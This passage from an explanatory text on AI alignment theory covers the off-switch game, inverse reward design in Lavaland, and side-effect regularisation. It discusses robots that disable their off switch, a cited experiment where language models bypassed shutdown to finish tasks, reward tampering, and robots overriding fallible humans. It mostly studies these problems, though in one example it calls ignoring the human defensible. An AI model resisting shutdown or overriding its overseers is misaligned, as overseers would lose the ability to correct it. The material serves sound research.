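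μ · m − 1.64 √(μᵀΣμ).

The planner can maximise this over all possible visit counts with standard convex optimisation. A job with a mean reward of 5 and a standard deviation of 3 then guarantees about 0.1, while one with a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1 guarantees about 2.4. The same method would not work for the gate, because the return depends on p² and would not follow a bell curve even if p did.

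## A robot that can be switched off

In the drinks example, a question was worth asking because the answer could change what the robot brought. Pressing a robot's off switch can give it useful information in the same way. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) used this idea to argue that a robot unsure what its principal wants has a reason to leave its off switch working.

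A robot with a fixed goal has no such reason to let people switch it off. It usually can't reach the goal once someone has turned it off. As the AI researcher Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Even without a built-in drive to survive, the robot does better by disabling its switch if it expects a human to press it at the wrong moment.

### The gain from waiting

The game has one human, one robot and one proposed action, which is worth U to the human. She knows U, but the robot has only a belief about it. The robot moves first and has three options:

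- It can act at once, without giving her a chance to stop it. This yields U.
- It can switch itself off, which yields 0.
- It can announce the action and wait. She then either lets it go ahead, which yields U, or presses the off switch, which yields 0.

The robot's payoff is whatever the human gets. If she is rational, she lets the robot go ahead when U is positive and presses the switch when U is negative, so waiting yields the larger of U and 0. A robot that doesn't wait can only compare the average value of the action with 0. The gain from waiting is therefore

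Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0).

The gain from waiting is never negative. If E[U] is positive, the robot would otherwise act, and waiting avoids acting when U is negative, for a gain of E[max(−U, 0)]. If E[U] is negative, the robot would otherwise switch itself off, and waiting lets it act when U is positive, for a gain of E[max(U, 0)]. Both gains are above zero whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

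Suppose U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting is worth 6 − 4 = 2 and switching off is worth 0. Waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. This is 4 more than acting, which is the expected loss that the human prevents by pressing the switch.

If the robot is certain of U, both terms in the formula equal max(U, 0), so the gain is zero. If it knows that U is 10, it gets 10 whether it acts or waits. The gain shrinks as the robot becomes more certain. If its belief is a bell curve with mean 2, the gain is about 3.1 when the standard deviation is 10 and less than 0.01 when it is 1.

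### Humans who press at the wrong time

Suppose now that the human makes the wrong decision with probability ε, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth

0.6 × (1 − ε) × 10 − 0.4 × ε × 10 = 6 − 10ε,

which is less than the 2 from acting once ε is above 0.4. A robot that acts at once is itself wrong 40 per cent of the time. Since a mistake in either direction loses 10, the decision should go to whoever makes fewer mistakes. If the robot were 95 per cent sure that the action was good, it would stop waiting once the human erred more than 5 per cent of the time. If it were certain, any error rate above zero would be too high. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this last point in general, and they don't regard it as a flaw. Their example is a self-driving car that takes a toddler to preschool alone, where a big red off switch within the child's reach would be irresponsible.

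People probably make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this with a probability π(U) of letting the robot go ahead that rises smoothly with U, much like the exp(βQ) rule. If the robot's belief is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from waiting becomes

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C),

where π′ is the slope of π, and C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The term |μ| Pr(C) is what the robot would expect to lose if the switch went off at random, as in a lightning strike. The other term is larger when the human's decisions follow U closely and when the robot has more to learn. If μ is 0, the robot loses nothing on average from a random press, so it should wait for any human who is even slightly more likely to allow a better action.

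*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) gives a formula that works for any belief about U, not just a bell curve, and allows separate error rates for good and bad actions without requiring the smooth error model. If the human blocks good actions with probability g and lets bad ones through with probability b, waiting in the example is worth 6(1 − g) − 4b. If she approves everything, waiting is worth 2, the same as acting, so the robot loses nothing by consulting her. Waiting is also worth 2 if she stops every bad action but blocks two out of three good ones.

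*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) goes further and defends some disobedience. It shows that when the human is not perfectly rational, a robot that acts on its own estimate of the reward parameter θ can do better than one that follows every order. But this depends on the robot's model of what she cares about. If the model leaves out features that matter to her, the robot obeys less than it should. Irrelevant extra features make it more obedient, so the paper suggests erring toward a model that is too complex rather than too simple.

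Human error therefore limits the result but does not refute it. Few adults would misjudge their own wishes 40 per cent of the time in a matter they care about. The condition is much harder to meet when the robot is confident, because even a careful person may make more mistakes than the robot itself expects to make.

### What the human has to know

So far, the robot has been uncertain about what the human wants. Suppose instead that it knows this exactly but is not sure whether a shelf will hold the box it is about to put there. The action is worth +10 to her if the shelf holds, which has probability 0.6, and −10 if it collapses. She knows no more about the shelf than the robot does, so she also expects the action to be worth 2 and always lets the robot go ahead. Waiting for her decision is therefore worth 2, the same as acting immediately. The robot no longer gains by waiting, although it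 is exactly as uncertain about U as before.

It would not help either if she pressed the switch on a hunch. If she lets the robot go ahead with probability q whatever the condition of the shelf, waiting is worth 2q, which is never more than 2. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that whenever the human's choice is independent of U, the robot can do at least as well by acting or by switching itself off as by waiting.

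If she built the shelf herself and knows whether it will hold, waiting is worth 6 again, even though the robot was never in doubt about her preferences. If U instead depends on a taste she hasn't discovered, as with the woman who had never tried celeriac, she can only guess, and waiting is worth 2. The robot has a reason to wait when the human knows more about U than it does and acts on what she knows. Uncertainty about preferences often provides this reason because people usually know their own tastes better than a robot does, but such uncertainty is neither necessary nor sufficient.

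Hadfield-Menell and colleagues emphasize preferences, but note in a footnote that a robot with full knowledge of them might still lack some crucial fact that the human has. The answer changes again when the robot also has private information, as in a later section. *Human Control* (2023) lists four conditions that together guarantee that an agent in an assistance game will shut down when it is certain that an attentive human would ask it to. Two of these conditions are that the human never requests an unnecessary shutdown and that the agent knows what she has observed, and neither is easy to ensure outside a model.

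### A wrong prior or a wrong reward function

The robot uses its own beliefs to calculate the gain from waiting, and these may be wrong. Suppose the action has a 0.6 chance of being good, but the robot's prior puts it at 0.95, and the human errs 10 per cent of the time. The robot calculates that acting is worth 9 and waiting 8.5, so it acts. In fact, acting is worth 2 and waiting 5. If the human never erred, the same prior would do no harm, because the robot would value waiting at 9.5 and so would wait.

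An error in the reward function can make even a perfect human's instructions useless. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which a risky course is worth 2 − 52θ to the human and a safe one is worth 1, with θ equally likely to be 0 or 1. In one case in ten, a sign error in the robot's code makes it calculate 2 + 52θ instead. It then values the risky course at either 2 or 54, both above 1, so nothing it could learn about θ would make it choose the safe one. In the 5 per cent of cases where the code is faulty and θ is 1, the human loses 50, which reduces the expected value of the game by 2.5. Since she can never earn more than 2, her expected payoff is negative whatever instructions she gives.

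Adding an off switch does not help if the robot decides whether to obey it. Carey therefore considers a robot with a hard-coded rule to shut down on command. The human can now order the safe course and then order a shutdown. This earns her 1 if the code is correct and 0 if it is faulty, or 0.9 on average. But if the faulty robot can take a route where she cannot press the switch, it takes that route and the expected value is negative again.

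If the robot's reward for accepting shutdown is large enough, it shuts down even when its code is correct, and the human gets nothing. The designers could instead give it exactly the reward it would have earned by continuing. In Carey's example, the faulty robot then accepts shutdown if avoiding the switch would slightly reduce its reward, but avoids the switch if doing so brings even a tiny benefit, such as spare parts from the dismantled button.

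The robot could test its model before relying on it. Milli and colleagues propose that the robot follow orders for a fixed number of steps and check how well its model predicts the orders. If the predictions are good, the robot starts to act on its own estimate. Otherwise, it keeps obeying. This test catches some errors, but Carey describes one it would miss. Suppose the robot's software records a good action and a bad one as the same action. The human always orders the good one, and the robot predicts her orders perfectly. After passing the test, the robot performs the bad action every time.

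Carey accepts that the theorems hold for a robot whose prior and reward function are free of errors. But people want an off switch mainly in case there is an error somewhere. This seems right, and it supports Carey's suggestion that the switch should depend on a small module that engineers can verify separately from the rest of the system.

### Costly answers and repeated jobs

Waiting may also take up the human's time. As with the question about drinks, the robot should wait only if the loss from taking her time is less than the gain from waiting, which is 4 in the original example. A robot that is certain of U should not wait if there is any such loss, even if she never errs. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, prove this for a version of the game in which the robot first estimates the human's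 utility function from a set of choices she sends it. They conclude that a human who values her role as supervisor should not penalise messages. She can follow this advice if the penalty is just a number in the robot's reward function, but not if it is time she actually loses by answering.

The loss from waiting matters less when the same decision comes up repeatedly. If that loss is 5, waiting before a single job is worth 1, so the robot should act and expect 2. But if it faces ten such jobs with the same U, it can wait once and follow her answer for all ten, which is worth 10 × 6 − 5 = 55, compared with 20 for acting every time. Once she has answered, however, the robot has no reason to wait before the other nine.

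If the human sometimes errs, the robot may stop waiting for her approval before it is certain. Suppose there are two jobs, waiting for an answer has no penalty, and she errs 10 per cent of the time. For the first job, waiting is worth 5 and acting immediately is worth 2, so the robot waits. If she approves, the probability that the action is good rises from 0.6 to 0.54/0.58, or about 0.93. For the second job, acting immediately is then worth about 8.6 and waiting about 8.3, so the robot should act without giving her the chance to stop it. With many jobs left, it might wait a few more times to learn for the later ones, but it would eventually be confident enough to stop waiting.

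### A robot with nothing left to learn

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on AI risk, calls the general form of this difficulty the problem of fully updated deference. A robot that defers to a human only because her decisions are informative has no reason to defer once it has learned everything useful it can from them. It may still be uncertain about her preferences. For example, it may think that the action has a 0.6 chance of being good, but if it expects no decision of hers to change that figure, it will act on the average of 2.

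In the off-switch game, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this an important limitation, because a robot with other sources might disable its switch, learn from those sources and then decide. Suppose the robot has records of the human's past choices, from which it can tell correctly in 95 per cent of cases whether she would want the action. If she errs 10 per cent of the time, waiting for her is worth 5, while disabling the switch and following the records is worth 5.5. The robot would gain nothing by also asking her, because it should trust the records whenever she disagreed with them.

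The robot's behavior is defensible here because the payoff is the human's own. If the figures are correct, she is better off by 0.5 when the robot ignores her. She does not need to stop a robot that knows her wishes better than her use of the button shows.

But the defence depends on the figures being correct. A robot with Carey's sign error would also have learned all it could and would expect to do better without the switch. More observation may not correct a false assumption, because the same choices can fit several combinations of preferences and biases. A robot that starts with the wrong combination can become confident in it and dismiss a press on the switch as one of the mistakes it expects from her. She would then be unable to stop it in the situation she wanted the switch for.

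Designers could try to prevent this by making the robot less certain than the evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues examine this option for a robot that receives a noisy signal of a customer's preference. Exaggerating the robot's uncertainty strengthens its incentive to wait, but the robot is most valuable to the customer when its uncertainty matches the evidence. The loss from exaggeration is larger when the robot has more actions to choose from. If the robot continues to learn, a wider prior may only postpone the problem, because further evidence will reduce the robot's uncertainty.

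### Doubts about the decision theory

The argument for waiting also assumes that the robot values information. I. J. Good (1967) proved that free information never lowers the expected utility of an agent that will use it to make a choice. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, points out that Good's theorem requires an agent that maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update its beliefs by Bayes' rule, but robots might meet neither condition.

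For instance, designers might want a robot that gives extra weight to bad outcomes, as many people do. Risk-weighted expected utility is one theory that allows this. The agent starts from the worst possible outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function of the probability of getting at least that much. Suppose the function squares the probability and the human errs 30 per cent of the time. Waiting leads to −10 with probability 0.12, to 0 with probability 0.46 and to +10 with probability 0.42. The risk-weighted value of waiting is −10 + 10 × 0.88² + 10 × 0.42², or about −0.5. Switching off has a value of 0, so the robot switches itself off before hearing her answer, although waiting has an expected utility of 3. The result is harmless here because the robot does nothing, but it shows that an agent can have a consistent reason to avoid free information.

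Exact updating by Bayes' rule is also NP-hard in general, so real robots can at best approximate it. Neth adds that a sufficiently advanced robot would recognise that its own updating might go wrong. An agent that assigns any positive probability to such an error can sometimes maximise expected utility by refusing free information.

Neth's other doubt, that the human may answer wrongly, applies even to an ideal Bayesian. A robot called Rob is considering an expensive hotel for Alice and believes the booking is equally likely to be worth anything from −10 to 90 to her. Booking at once has an expected value of 40. If Alice always answers correctly, deferring to her has an expected value of 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. If she answers wrongly with probability ε, that value falls to 40.5 − 41ε, which is below 40 once ε exceeds about 1.2 per cent. People make mistakes more often than that, because they mishear,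 misspeak and deceive themselves.

This does not contradict Good's theorem, because a robot that defers to Alice does more than learn her answer. It also gives up the option of booking the hotel against her decision. At an error rate of 2 per cent, deferring is worth slightly less than 40, while learning her answer is worth exactly 40 because Rob would book the hotel whatever she said. Rob would have an incentive to listen to her and then ignore her, which Neth calls "cold comfort".

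A referee replied that a robot with good reason to doubt an answer should not follow it. Neth agrees that this looks acceptable if the robot's prior is reasonable. But the off-switch game was supposed to free designers from specifying the human's preferences correctly, and specifying a correct prior over those preferences is presumably just as hard. Neth also does not think it is enough for the robot to defer in most cases, since a single failure might be irreversible. Russell's example is a plan to stop climate change that permanently turns the sky orange.

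Benavoli and colleagues answer a similar list of objections. On the difficulty of exact updating, they report 1,000 simulations in which a robot learned from 30 noisy comparisons between options. A robot that kept only a single best estimate of the human's utility function never deferred. Robots that kept an approximate probability distribution sometimes deferred, and their decisions varied little with the quality of the approximation. They also include human error in their model from the start, but they leave open whether a robot will keep updating its beliefs correctly.

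The simulations suggest that a robot that updates only roughly will still show some deference, but they do not restore the guarantee that Neth questions. The result that Benavoli and colleagues prove for an uncertain robot and a fallible human is also conditional, because the robot defers only if deferring has the highest expected value.

### Forced choices between incomparable options

Benavoli and colleagues also argue that some apparent human error comes from the way people have to state their preferences. They drop the assumption that a person can always rank two options or call them equally good. She may care about several things, with a separate utility function for each. If one option is better in one respect and worse in another, she may be unable to rank them.

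Suppose a robot proposes to install a camera at its principal's door, which would improve her security by 4 and reduce her privacy by 3. To say yes or no, she has to weigh the two. Benavoli and colleagues assume that her weights vary somewhat from one occasion to the next. If the weight on security is 0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1, the camera has an average value of 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 3 = 0.5. But she says no whenever the weight on security falls below about 0.43, which happens about 24 per cent of the time.

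A robot that assumes she has a single utility function treats these refusals as mistakes. If it is certain that the camera is worth 0.5 to her, it installs the camera without asking, because it calculates that this yields 0.5, while asking yields 0.76 × 0.5 = 0.38. But her refusals come from the conflict between security and privacy, not from carelessness, since she would never have refused a device that improved both.

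Benavoli and colleagues address this by letting her answer that neither option is better. The robot then keeps a separate estimate for each utility function and prefers one option to another only if it is better in every respect. They prove that deferring to a rational human is never dominated under this rule, meaning no other option is clearly better. This result is weaker than the original theorem, in which waiting was the best choice for an uncertain robot. Installing the camera is not dominated either, since it is better for her security. The robot refrains from installing it only because Benavoli and colleagues also assume that the robot takes no action when it cannot rank its options.

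Benavoli and colleagues apply the argument to language models, which developers often train on people's choices between two answers. People usually have to pick one even if each answer is better in some respect, a procedure the researchers call "flawed from the start". Their proofs show that forced choices can make a consistent person look erratic, but the researchers did not train a language model on data that let people decline to choose, so the size of the effect in practice is unknown.

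### Giving the off switch priority

In all the arguments for waiting so far, the robot's obedience depends on what it expects to gain from obeying. Benavoli and colleagues propose giving the shutdown instruction its own priority. They cite an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which language models had to complete three tasks after a warning that starting the next one would trigger a shutdown. Some models, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes bypassed the shutdown to finish their tasks.

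A large fixed reward for obeying would not always prevent this. If obeying is worth 100 and each completed task is worth 10, the robot does better by ignoring the instruction when it has more than ten tasks left. An infinite reward would make every total infinite, so the robot could not compare the tasks. Benavoli and colleagues instead use a lexicographic ordering, in which the robot first compares its options by whether they comply with the human's instruction about shutdown. It considers the tasks only to decide between options that are equal in that respect, so no number of tasks can outweigh the instruction.

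*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from an impossibility result. It considers POMDPs in which the agent can shut down or can tamper with its reward to receive a very high constant amount from then on. An agent that maximises the discounted sum of a single reward function cannot meet all five standard criteria for accepting correction in every such problem, whichever function is chosen. Its proposed solution also uses separate reward functions in a strict order, with safety before the task.

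This ordering avoids the problem of fully updated deference, because the robot obeys even when it has nothing left to learn from the human. But the robot can also no longer distinguish good instructions from bad ones. In the original example, a robot that always obeys gets 6 − 10ε. If the human errs more than 40 per cent of the time, the robot would get more by acting.

Benavoli and colleagues consider strict priority more workable for shutdown than for most other rules. A robot that put "do not kill" above everything else might refuse to drive at all, since every journey carries some risk of a fatal accident. An instruction to shut down is comparatively clear, and people can prepare for its consequences, for example by having a qualified pilot on board when an autopilot is switched off. The car with the toddler has no qualified driver, so it would need a safe way to stop by itself before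 its designers could give the off switch strict priority.

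## A robot that meets terrain its designer never priced

An off switch helps only if someone is there to press it. A robot that works out of sight has to rely on the reward function its designer wrote, and she may not have anticipated everything it will meet. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) study a robot that has to drive to a target. Its designer expects lawns and dirt paths, so she writes a proxy reward that favours short routes and penalises grass. The robot behaves well in her training map, but she then sends it to a place with lava, which she didn't consider when she wrote the reward.

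### Why a perfect map does not help

Suppose the proxy reward is 20 for reaching the target and −1 for each step on dirt. The designer never thought of lava, so its weight in the proxy is 0. In the new map, one route has four steps of dirt and two of lava, and the other has ten steps of dirt. The robot values the first at 20 − 4 + 0 = 16 and the second at 20 − 10 = 10, so it crosses the lava. If the designer would have assigned −50 to each lava step, the first route is worth 20 − 4 − 100 = −84 to the designer.

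The robot wrongly treats the 0 as the designer's judgement that lava is harmless, when she made no judgement about lava. It has made no mistake about the world. Its map shows exactly where the lava is, and it may have predicted that it would reach the target with ruined wheels, so a better sensor would leave the values at 16 and 10.

Greater competence can make this kind of error worse. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, model an agent that knows its environment and maximises a fixed proxy reward for outcomes. An untrained humanoid robot acting at random would probably fall over, but a superintelligent robot maximising an arbitrary reward function might rearrange the world into whatever scored highest. Marklund and colleagues give conditions under which a sufficiently capable agent causes a catastrophe unless the designer supplies an impractically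 large amount of information about her preferences. They assume that, given those preferences, the proxy carries no information about the environment the agent will face. This assumption fits the lava example, because the designer would have written the same 0 whether or not there was lava ahead.

Marklund and colleagues conclude that people have to limit the capabilities of an agent with a fixed objective of this kind, and prove that the right limit can still produce valuable outcomes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead change how the robot interprets the proxy.

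### The proxy as evidence

In inverse reward design, the robot treats the proxy as evidence about the true reward function. It assumes that the designer probably chose a proxy that led to good behaviour in the training map. If w is a list of possible true weights for the terrains, the robot's belief after seeing the proxy is

P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) · exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w).

Here w̃ is the proxy's list of weights, M̃ is the training map, and P(w) is the robot's prior. The feature counts φ̃ are the average number of steps the robot takes on each terrain when it follows the proxy in the training map, so w·φ̃ is the value of that behaviour if w is correct. β measures how reliably the designer picks good proxies. Z(w) is the sum of the same exponential over every proxy she could have written. Without it, the formula would favour any w that gave high rewards to all behaviour.

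Suppose the training map has a dirt route of six steps and a grass shortcut of four. The designer chose between a proxy that sends the robot along the dirt and one that sends it over the grass, and she chose the dirt proxy. The robot knows that a dirt step loses 1, but initially thinks a grass step is equally likely to lose 1 or 3. Let β be 1. If grass loses 3, the dirt route is better by 6, and she would have chosen the dirt proxy with probability 0.998. If grass loses 1, the shortcut is better by 2, and she would have chosen the dirt proxy with probability 0.12. Given her choice, the robot should be 89 per cent sure that a grass step loses 3.

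The training map contains no lava, so the number of lava steps is zero under every proxy, and the lava weight cancels out of the formula. The robot's belief about lava therefore does not change unless the prior links lava to some other terrain.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to how people interpret speech. A listener who hears that some of the apples are red usually infers that not all of them are, because the speaker could easily have said "all". The robot similarly considers what else the designer could have written, and finds that a proxy with a heavy lava penalty would have led to the same behaviour in training.

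Z(w) is hard to compute because the robot has to solve a planning problem for each possible proxy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues try two approximations. The first uses a random sample of proxies, and the second sums over all possible routes instead, which turns the problem into ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. The robot works out how it would behave under the proxy in the training map, then updates as if it had watched β demonstrations of that behaviour.

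Automating the designer's job would not remove the need for this inference. *RDA* (2026) defines reward design as the search for a reward function whose learned policy best satisfies an instruction, such as a text or a video, in a given environment. If that environment contains no lava, penalising lava gives a reward function no advantage in the search.

### Why inference alone does not produce caution

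Suppose the robot's prior makes each lava step equally likely to be worth −20 or +20. The mean is 0, the same as in the proxy. As the drinks example showed, a robot that maximises expected reward plans with the mean, so it again values the lava route at 16 and crosses, even though its prior now represents uncertainty about the value of lava.

The prior itself could make the robot avoid lava. If the robot expected to lose an average of more than 3 per step on unfamiliar terrain, the lava route would be worth less than 10 and the robot would take the detour. But someone would have to choose that average before knowing what the robot might meet.

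Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use risk-averse planning instead. The robot samples possible weights from its belief and picks the route with the best worst case across the sample. If the sample includes both −20 and +20, the lava route's worst case is 16 − 40 = −24 and the detour's is 10, so the robot takes the detour. Hadfield-Menell notes in his dissertation that the worst value in a sample tends to lie near a low percentile of the whole distribution. The method therefore resembles the percentile criterion, and the sample size controls how cautious the robot is.

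The robot can look for the worst case over the whole route or separately at each step. Suppose a route has one step of lava and one of ash, and the sample contains two sets of weights. In one, lava is worth −20 and ash +20, and in the other the values are reversed. The whole route is worth 0 under both, but taking the worst value at each step gives −40. That total combines opinions no single designer could hold together, an inconsistency that Regan and Boutilier took care to exclude. In preliminary tests, though, the step-by-step version was much better at keeping the robot out of the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suspect that this is because their sample was small. The step-by-step version can use a different set of weights to penalise each bad terrain, whereas the whole-route version needs a single set that penalises them all.

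Worst cases also depend on where each set of weights has its zero, whereas adding a constant to the tea drinker's utilities made no difference to the robot that planned with averages. Suppose action A is better than action B by 10 under one set of weights and worse by 1 under another. If B counts as 0 under both, A is worth 10 or −1, and the robot picks B because A's worst case is negative. If A counts as 0 instead, B is worth −10 or 1, and the robot picks A. The robot can't learn where to put the zero from the training map, because adding a constant to the value of every route there leaves its belief unchanged.

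The robot therefore needs a reference point. If the starting position is set to 0 under all weights, a very uncertain robot tends to stay there. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got the best results by setting the robot's average behaviour in training to 0. They attribute this to the similarity of their maps, which usually let the robot find a route much like one from training. They expect the best reference point to vary with the situation.

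### The Lavaland experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in a grid world called Lavaland. The training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass. The test maps were 5 per cent lava, 66.5 per cent dirt and 28.5 per cent grass. The researchers compared how often the robot entered a lava cell with how often a robot that took the proxy literally did.

In the simplest test, the robot could recognise each terrain, including lava, but the training map gave no information about the lava weight. A second test used two sensors whose readings matched for every cell in training. In the test map, one sensor read lava as the target and the other read it as grass, and the proxy used only the first sensor. A literal robot might therefore drive into the lava. The inferring robot could not tell from the training map which sensor the designer cared about, so it went to a target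 that both sensors recognised.

The other two tests had no label for lava. The robot received 50 numbers for each cell, drawn from a distribution that depended on the terrain. A simulated designer intended a reward of 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. In one test, she fitted a linear reward function to the raw numbers from 1,000 examples of these terrains. In the other, she first built a classifier that labelled every cell as dirt, grass or target, then assigned a reward to each label.

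The inferring robot entered the lava substantially less often than the literal one in the first two tests and in the test with raw numbers. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published the rates as bar charts without exact figures. Both robots did much worse with the classifier, which had to give every lava cell one of the three familiar labels, so there was a fair chance it would label at least one lava cell as the target.

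The researchers drew the proxies at random in the first two tests and used the simulated designer in the others, so the results don't show how well the method handles the mistakes that people actually make, which may be systematic. The method also needs a prior that includes something close to the true reward function. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues considered only rewards that are weighted sums of features, and they point out that if the robot saw terrain as red, green and blue values, probably no weighted sum of those values would represent what the designer wants.

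### The cost of avoiding everything new

A robot that plans for the worst also avoids good things it has never seen, such as a giant pot of gold. It cannot tell gold from lava because neither was in the training map. In the example, if each lava step were really worth +20, the lava route would be worth 56, and the cautious robot would earn 46 less by taking the detour.

The robot could distinguish them by asking the designer. If it learned the value of lava before choosing, it would get 56 or 10 with equal probability, or 33 on average. This is 17 more than an expected-reward planner gets by crossing without asking, and 23 more than the cautious robot gets from the detour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected such follow-up questions to be the key to dealing with misspecified objectives.

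In a related method from Hadfield-Menell's dissertation, the designer writes a separate proxy for each of several training maps, and the robot multiplies together the evidence from all the proxies. If one map contains lava and its proxy keeps the robot off the lava, the lava weight no longer cancels. Each proxy has to work only in its own map, so the designer does not need to find one set of numbers that works everywhere.

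In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), a robot learns from a person's demonstrations, then asks for new ones that focus on features she seems to have neglected. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning would treat the old and new demonstrations as equally informative. The paper's method instead gives each feature its own value of β. For a neglected feature, β is low in the first demonstrations and high in the later ones, where the robot has asked her to pay attention to it. The robot can then attribute her earlier behaviour to inattention rather than indifference to that feature.

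A robot can also use what a new object has in common with familiar ones. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) uses a language model to compare demonstrations that a person prefers with other behaviour in the same scenes and summarise her intent. If she keeps a coffee cup away from a laptop, for example, the summary might be "avoid liquids near water-sensitive electronics". When the robot meets a new object, the method uses the language model to check whether the object plays the same role as a familiar one. If the intent is to pack art supplies, the robot treats modelling clay like the paintbrush from training, even though a dish scrubber looks more like the brush. In four simulated tasks with more than 50 unfamiliar objects, this worked better than matching objects by appearance or by the similarity of their descriptions.

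A robot of this kind could pick up gold it had never seen before. But it makes a yes-or-no decision about each object and then applies a fixed reward function. If the language model wrongly matched lava with dirt, the robot would have no remaining uncertainty to make it cautious, and it would cross the lava. The method relies on the language model's common sense instead of assuming that everything new is dangerous. That seems reasonable for packing a bag but riskier where a single mistake can destroy the robot.

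*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) applies caution during training, using a learning algorithm designed to make weaker updates where the proxy is likely to differ greatly from the true reward. The paper measures misalignment by the average size of this difference in the states and actions the agent visits. The measure ignores the sign of the difference, so a policy that minimised it would avoid gold that the proxy undervalues as well as lava that the proxy penalises too little.

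### A robot that will learn the true reward later

Sometimes the robot doesn't have to work out the true reward because someone will eventually tell it. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022) call this a delayed specification game in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*. The robot has a belief over reward functions, and the human reveals the true one at a random time. Until then, the robot can learn nothing more about the reward, and its actions don't affect when the human reveals it. Turner and colleagues compare the robot to a driver without a passenger, who waits where many likely customers are within easy reach.

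Once the robot knows the true reward function, it should follow the best policy for it. If the answer comes at time t, the value of the robot's behaviour is

E[ Σ γⁱ R̄(sᵢ) + γᵗ V̄*(sₜ) ],

where the sum covers the steps before t, and R̄ is the mean reward function. To find V̄*(s), the robot works out the best value it could reach from state s under each possible reward function, then averages these values. The first term is the familiar result about averaging. In the second, the robot chooses its policy after it learns the reward, so it averages over maxima, as in the off-switch game. This term rewards the robot for staying able to pursue many different goals.

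Suppose a robot is clearing a storeroom while its principal is away. It can shove a crate into a corner, where the crate will be stuck for good, and earn 5 for fast work. Or it can set the crate aside more slowly and earn 3. Its principal is equally likely to want the crate in the corner or by the door, and having it in the right place is worth another 10. Shoving it into the corner is worth 5 + 5 = 10 on average. If she returns in time to say where she wants it, setting it aside is worth 3 + 10 = 13. If she doesn't, the robot has to guess, and setting it aside is worth only 3 + 5 = 8 on average. The slower option is better if the probability that she returns in time is above 0.4.

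Turner and colleagues also prove that this problem becomes an ordinary MDP if the correction has the same probability p of arriving at each step. Planning is then much easier than in a general POMDP. The robot can find its best policy before the correction by using the reward (1 − p)R̄(s) + pV̄*(s) and the discount factor (1 − p)γ. With an average wait of ten steps, p is 0.1. If the correction never comes, the robot can do no better than maximise the mean reward.

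The proofs assume that the robot can't influence the correction. Turner and colleagues warn that a robot trying to keep its options open might stop people from correcting it, to pursue its current objective, or might wander too far away for them to reach it. A robot that could delay the human's message would again face the incentives of the off-switch game.

Their experiments use an earlier method called attainable utility preservation (AUP). An AUP agent receives the reward its designer specified, minus a penalty for each action that, compared with doing nothing, changes its ability to achieve a set of randomly generated goals. The penalty applies to gains in ability as well as losses, whereas the theorem favours gains.

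Turner and colleagues compared AUP with an agent that only maximised the specified reward for reaching a goal. In one grid world, the short route to the goal pushed a crate irreversibly into a corner. In the other, the agent could bump into a person walking back and forth. They scored each agent as if it learned the true reward after ten steps and acted optimally from then on. Neither agent saw the reward functions used for scoring.

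| Reward functions used for scoring | AUP's advantage with the crate | AUP's advantage with the person |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 random reward functions, mean | 15.59 | 1.22 |
| The same 1,000, median | 10.27 | −0.03 |
| Reach the goal without the side effect | 472 | 495 |
| The exact opposite of that reward | −2 | −20 |

AUP did better on 78 per cent of the random reward functions with the crate but on only 49 per cent with the person, and Turner and colleagues are unsure why. The large advantages in the third row don't surprise them, because AUP's designers built it to pass such tests. The last row is more informative, because AUP lost little even when the true reward was the opposite of the intended one, so it had kept the ability to pursue either one.

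These worlds were small enough that the researchers could compute optimal policies exactly, and the researchers left larger worlds for future work. They also did not prove that AUP solves the delayed specification game. The theorems take the robot's uncertainty about the reward as given, but in practice designers may find even that uncertainty hard to specify.

A robot that expects a correction has a good reason to avoid lava that would destroy it, because it could not pursue any goal afterwards. It has less reason to avoid harm that has no lasting effect. Suppose the quickest route takes a noisy robot past a bedroom at night, and the robot has no idea whether noise is good or bad, so the mean reward it assigns to noise is 0. The noise doesn't limit what the robot can do later, so neither term of the formula penalizes the noise. The robot would keep waking the sleeper until someone told it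 to stop, whereas a robot that planned for the worst case would have taken another route from the start.

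## An assistant that infers a building plan from a player's actions

The robots in the last two sections learned their principals' preferences from an off switch, a written reward or one late correction. An assistant that works beside its principal can learn from everything she does. Laidlaw and colleagues built such an assistant for Minecraft, a video game in which players build with cubic blocks. The assistant helps a player build a house from a plan only the player can see.

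The building site is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells, each either empty or filled with one of nine types of block. The player and the assistant both see the whole site and each other's moves. At each step, each can move, place a block, break a block or do nothing. The plan is the hidden reward parameter θ. An action earns 1 if it brings the site closer to the plan and loses 1 if it takes the site further away. The player and the assistant share all rewards.

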